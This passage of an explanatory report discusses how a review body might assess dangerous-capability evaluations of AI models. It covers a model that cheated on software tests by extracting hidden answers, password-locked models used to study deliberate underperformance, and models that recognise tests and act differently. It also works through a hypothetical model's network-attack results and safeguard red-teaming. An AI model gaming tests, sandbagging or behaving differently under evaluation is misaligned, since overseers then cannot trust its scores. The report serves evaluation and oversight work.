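| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If 50 test attacks all fail, reviewers still can't rule out a success rate of 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who also tried 50 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So reviewers need to compare the number of test runs with the number of attempts attackers could make.

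The calculation accounts only for chance. If testers forgot to give the model a tool it needed, the model would fail all of 1,000 attempts, and the table would give a success rate below 0.3%.

### One model with three time horizons

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model could complete half the time, at 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes.

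None of the three rules is right for every purpose. When the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, it showed some hacking skill but not that it could write the program. Counting that as success exaggerates its engineering ability, while counting it as failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. The upper end of its range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

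Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so a couple of cheated runs can change the estimate a lot.

A reviewer could say from these figures that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was probably at least five hours, the bottom of the interval under the strictest rule, but couldn't set an upper limit. If a threshold were 40 hours, the reviewer would have to ask for more evidence, starting with a repeat of the tasks on which the model cheated, after someone had fixed the bugs and spelled out what the model may not do. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

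Longer tests will help only partly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A reviewer shouldn't assume that a model with a long horizon on automatically scored software tasks can manage open-ended research of the same length.

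### A trial that found no significant benefit

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, and its results are easy to misread. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

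The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

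Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing through the required stages, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is decent evidence against a fivefold benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, at least for novices like these.

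Newer models may help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41%, about twice what the original count implied. Many of the others had received bad advice from the AI, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

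Computer-based tests can also give very different results from laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this trial with a computer-based study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A reviewer who saw just one of the two studies would misjudge how much AI helps.

Developers are already using smaller studies than these. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus when using the company's Beam model and when using Kimi K3. The small trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. The company used it as one input when judging how much risk Beam would add. A reviewer should ask for the confidence interval for the difference between the models,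 since a small trial can easily miss a large effect.

A review body could not run a proper laboratory trial within 30 days. A member of the novice trial's team, writing for METR (2026), notes that four frontier models came out during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still predictive. The body could commission these trials separately from its reviews and use the latest results in each review.

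### When "below threshold" may be wrong

A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back. The reviewers need different evidence for each possibility.

| Possible problem | What a low score would then mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The model can do more with better tools or more computation | Scores at several computation limits; tests by people with time to improve the prompts and tools |
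| Deliberate underperformance | The score reflects what the model chose to do | Reasoning traces; scores after further training on similar tasks; any easy tasks it failed while solving hard ones |
| Recognising the test | The model may behave differently with real users | Runs in more realistic settings; records of the model's behaviour in ordinary internal use |

A model that fails a task can sometimes solve it with more computation alone. In one set of cyber tests, AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. In the simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. If scores are still rising at the highest limit tested, reviewers should treat the result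 as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they improve their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the result will be too high, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Researchers have studied it by training models to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability. But this method requires good answers to train on, which is a problem when the test asks for something no expert has done. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research, still listed the method's reliability as an open question when it invited research proposals. It also asked how easily a developer could train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test without anyone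 noticing. A body that receives the finished model from the developer has to consider both that the developer may have trained it to underperform and that further training may not reveal this.

Good behaviour is less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, and a model may recognise this without mentioning it in writing. But recognition doesn't prove that the model held back. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment and still cheated openly.

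Heron's reasoning traces arrive on day 7. In 40 of the 50 runs, the model had written that the network looked like a test. It succeeded in 2 of those 40 runs (5%) and in 3 of the other 10 (30%). A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The 10 runs may have used easier versions of the network, or Heron may have done less than its best when it suspected a test. The developer had stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens.

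The body asks its tester to fill the network with old emails and ordinary traffic, raise the limit to 100 million tokens and run the test 50 times without safeguards. Heron succeeds in 14 runs, or 28%, with an interval from 17% to 42%. The reviewers can't tell whether the realism or the extra computation changed the result, because they had no time to test them separately. This doesn't matter for the threshold, since criminals would attack a real network and could pay for the computation. The test clearly doesn't show that Heron's success rate is below 20%.

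### The closed meeting

If safeguards keep out three-quarters of the criminal groups, the cut-off in the hospital example rises to 60%, well above the top of Heron's interval. So the meeting is mostly about the safeguards. The only evidence about them is a test in which outsiders spent 12 hours trying to get past them and failed.

Before the discussion, each member privately writes down the probability that the safeguards are that strong. Seven members write 55, 55, 60, 60, 60, 65 and 70%, and the other two write 20 and 10%. A vote would be seven to two in favour of the safeguards, but the average estimate is only 51%, and no member is very confident that they would work.

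A vote is quick, records who disagreed and prevents one stubborn member from holding up the advice. But it counts a member who is barely persuaded the same as one who is certain, and whoever writes the question can influence the result. Requiring consensus makes the majority answer the doubters' arguments. It also tempts members to accept vague wording, and a single member can insist on removing an inconvenient sentence, as governments do with the IPCC's summary for policymakers.

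Members' views may also converge for the wrong reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the novice trial's results and one another's forecasts. Because they saw both, the convergence alone doesn't show whether the results persuaded them or they deferred to the group.

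Members should try to agree on the facts, such as the number of successes and what the test left out, and vote on the advice. They should give their probabilities before and after the discussion, so readers can see whether anyone changed their mind. Trial boards reduce the room for argument by fixing their stopping rules in advance, and the review body's published threshold has some of the same effect.

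### Risk alone, or risk and benefit

The reviewers could advise only on how dangerous Heron is, or they could also consider what people would lose without it. The hospital example gives a rough idea of the difference. Without Heron, there is one disaster a year. If Heron went on general sale and its safeguards kept out three-quarters of the groups, there would be about 0.8 more disasters a year, allowing for better tools. If the safeguards kept nobody out, there would be 3.2 more. Legislators have agreed to tolerate two.

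Heron's developer replies that hospitals could use the model to find their own weaknesses, and that this would prevent two disasters a year. If so, general release would save lives overall as long as the safeguards held. If hospitals were slow to use it and prevented only one disaster in five years, release would do more harm than good whether or not the safeguards held. The developer has tested Heron as an attacker hundreds of times, counting tests of earlier versions, but has never measured how much it helps a hospital's defenders. The choice would then depend on an estimate of disasters prevented that has less evidence behind it than any of the other numbers and comes from the company that wants to sell the model.

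Reviewers who advise on risk alone would have an incentive to be too cautious. People would blame them for an attack they failed to foresee, but hardly anyone would blame them for a weakness that a hospital never found because it didn't have Heron.

The body should advise on risk and estimate how much each possible release condition would reduce it, while the official who decides on the release weighs the benefits. The body should still examine claimed benefits that concern the same harm, because its members can judge, for example, whether a model helps people defend hospitals against attacks. They aren't especially qualified to weigh the harm from those attacks against the benefits of faster medical research or cheaper software.

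Conditions on release can also give the members a middle option. If the developer releases Heron only to customers it has checked, hospitals can use it while most criminals can't. The members vote seven to two to recommend this.

### The draft, the comments and the advice

The developer receives the draft on day 20. It has five days to correct facts and ten to identify trade secrets. The rules of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, would suit a review body at this stage. Developers may point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also states whether its redactions affect the conclusions and publishes corrections if it later finds mistakes. METR's arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5 was looser. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

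Heron's developer finds a mistake. In two of the 14 successful runs, the model used a password that the tester had accidentally left in a file. Counting those runs as failures gives 12 successes in 50, or 24%, and discarding them gives 12 in 48, or 25%. The reviewers correct the figure, but the finding stays the same because the developer needed five or fewer successes. The developer also argues that 12 hours of testing was enough for the safeguards. This is a matter of judgement, so the body prints the objection beside its advice and doesn't change the text.

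A good finding includes its range and the assumptions behind it. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful pattern. It gives a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and limits its conclusion to two dangers. It also depends on the model having no major changes in its architecture or training incentives. The advice on Heron might read:

> The evidence does not show that Heron is below the network-attack threshold. Without safeguards, it reached the main servers of a test network with no active defenders in 12 of 50 runs (95% interval 14% to 37%; the cut-off is 20%). We have high confidence that Heron has this ability, but low confidence, about 50%, that its safeguards would keep out three-quarters of criminal groups. The developer should run Heron only on its own servers and release it only to vetted customers. It should also keep the safeguards that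 we examined, let independent testers attack them for 60 days, and report any general jailbreak within 24 hours. Two of our nine members would postpone every release until those tests end, because they consider 12 hours of attacks on the safeguards too little evidence. This advice does not cover biology, and it expires on 30 September 2027, or sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change.

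The official and the developer get this text on day 30, with the full evidence attached. The public gets the same text, about 150 words long, along with the developer's objection, the test settings and a list of what the body withheld. The withheld material would include the transcripts of the 12 successful runs, which contain working instructions for attacking a hospital.

The expiry date prevents the developer from advertising old advice after the facts have changed. It also gives the body a reason to review the model again even if nothing dramatic happens. Three months suits Heron because the tests of its safeguards should be finished by then.

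### Reopening the advice

A new version of the same model may need a new review even if the developer keeps the name. The improvement from 3 to 6 completed runs came from a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI listed other changes that might call for new tests, including web search, a longer memory for each conversation, and access that lets customers train the model further. Outsiders can also cause such a change by publishing better agent software or a way around the safeguards.

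The body should reopen its advice on Heron if any of these things happens:

- The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or breaks a condition.
- Someone publishes a jailbreak that works generally.
- A customer or criminal does something with Heron that the reviewers thought unlikely.
- The body or its tester finds a mistake that could alter the finding.
- A new trial shows that the quicker tests no longer predict real harm.

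Coefficient Giving considers it an open question which improvements should trigger a new evaluation and how anyone would reliably notice them. A full review after every small update would overwhelm the body. Instead, the body could have the developer repeat 20 of the network attacks after each update, and reopen the case if Heron succeeded nine times or more. If Heron's true success rate were still 24%, this would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time. If an update doubled that rate, the check would catch it about 69% of the time. That is good enough for a routine check, but it would miss many smaller improvements, so the expiry date is still necessary.

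New advice helps only if somebody can still act on it. While Heron runs on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards, close accounts or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A government could order websites to take the files down, but it couldn't find every private copy.

The proposal to run laboratory trials twice a year depends on the same point. Its author accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk only if developers can strengthen their safeguards when a trial has bad results. He says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases.

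Reviewers of published weights must therefore give the safeguards little or no credit. The cut-off for Heron would be 20% instead of 60%, so its 12 successes in 50 (24%) would count against release. The margin for better tools would also have to cover years instead of months. The hospital example allowed for tools raising the score by half. If they might eventually triple Heron's score, the cut-off at the time of testing would fall to 10%.

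Publishing the weights would let a hospital run Heron without sending patients' data to anyone, and would let independent researchers study how it works. The developer could keep the model on its own servers for the first six months, let outsiders attack it, and ask for separate advice before publishing the weights. If the body discovered a mistake after publication, it could warn hospitals and help them fix their networks, but criminals who had downloaded the weights would still have them.
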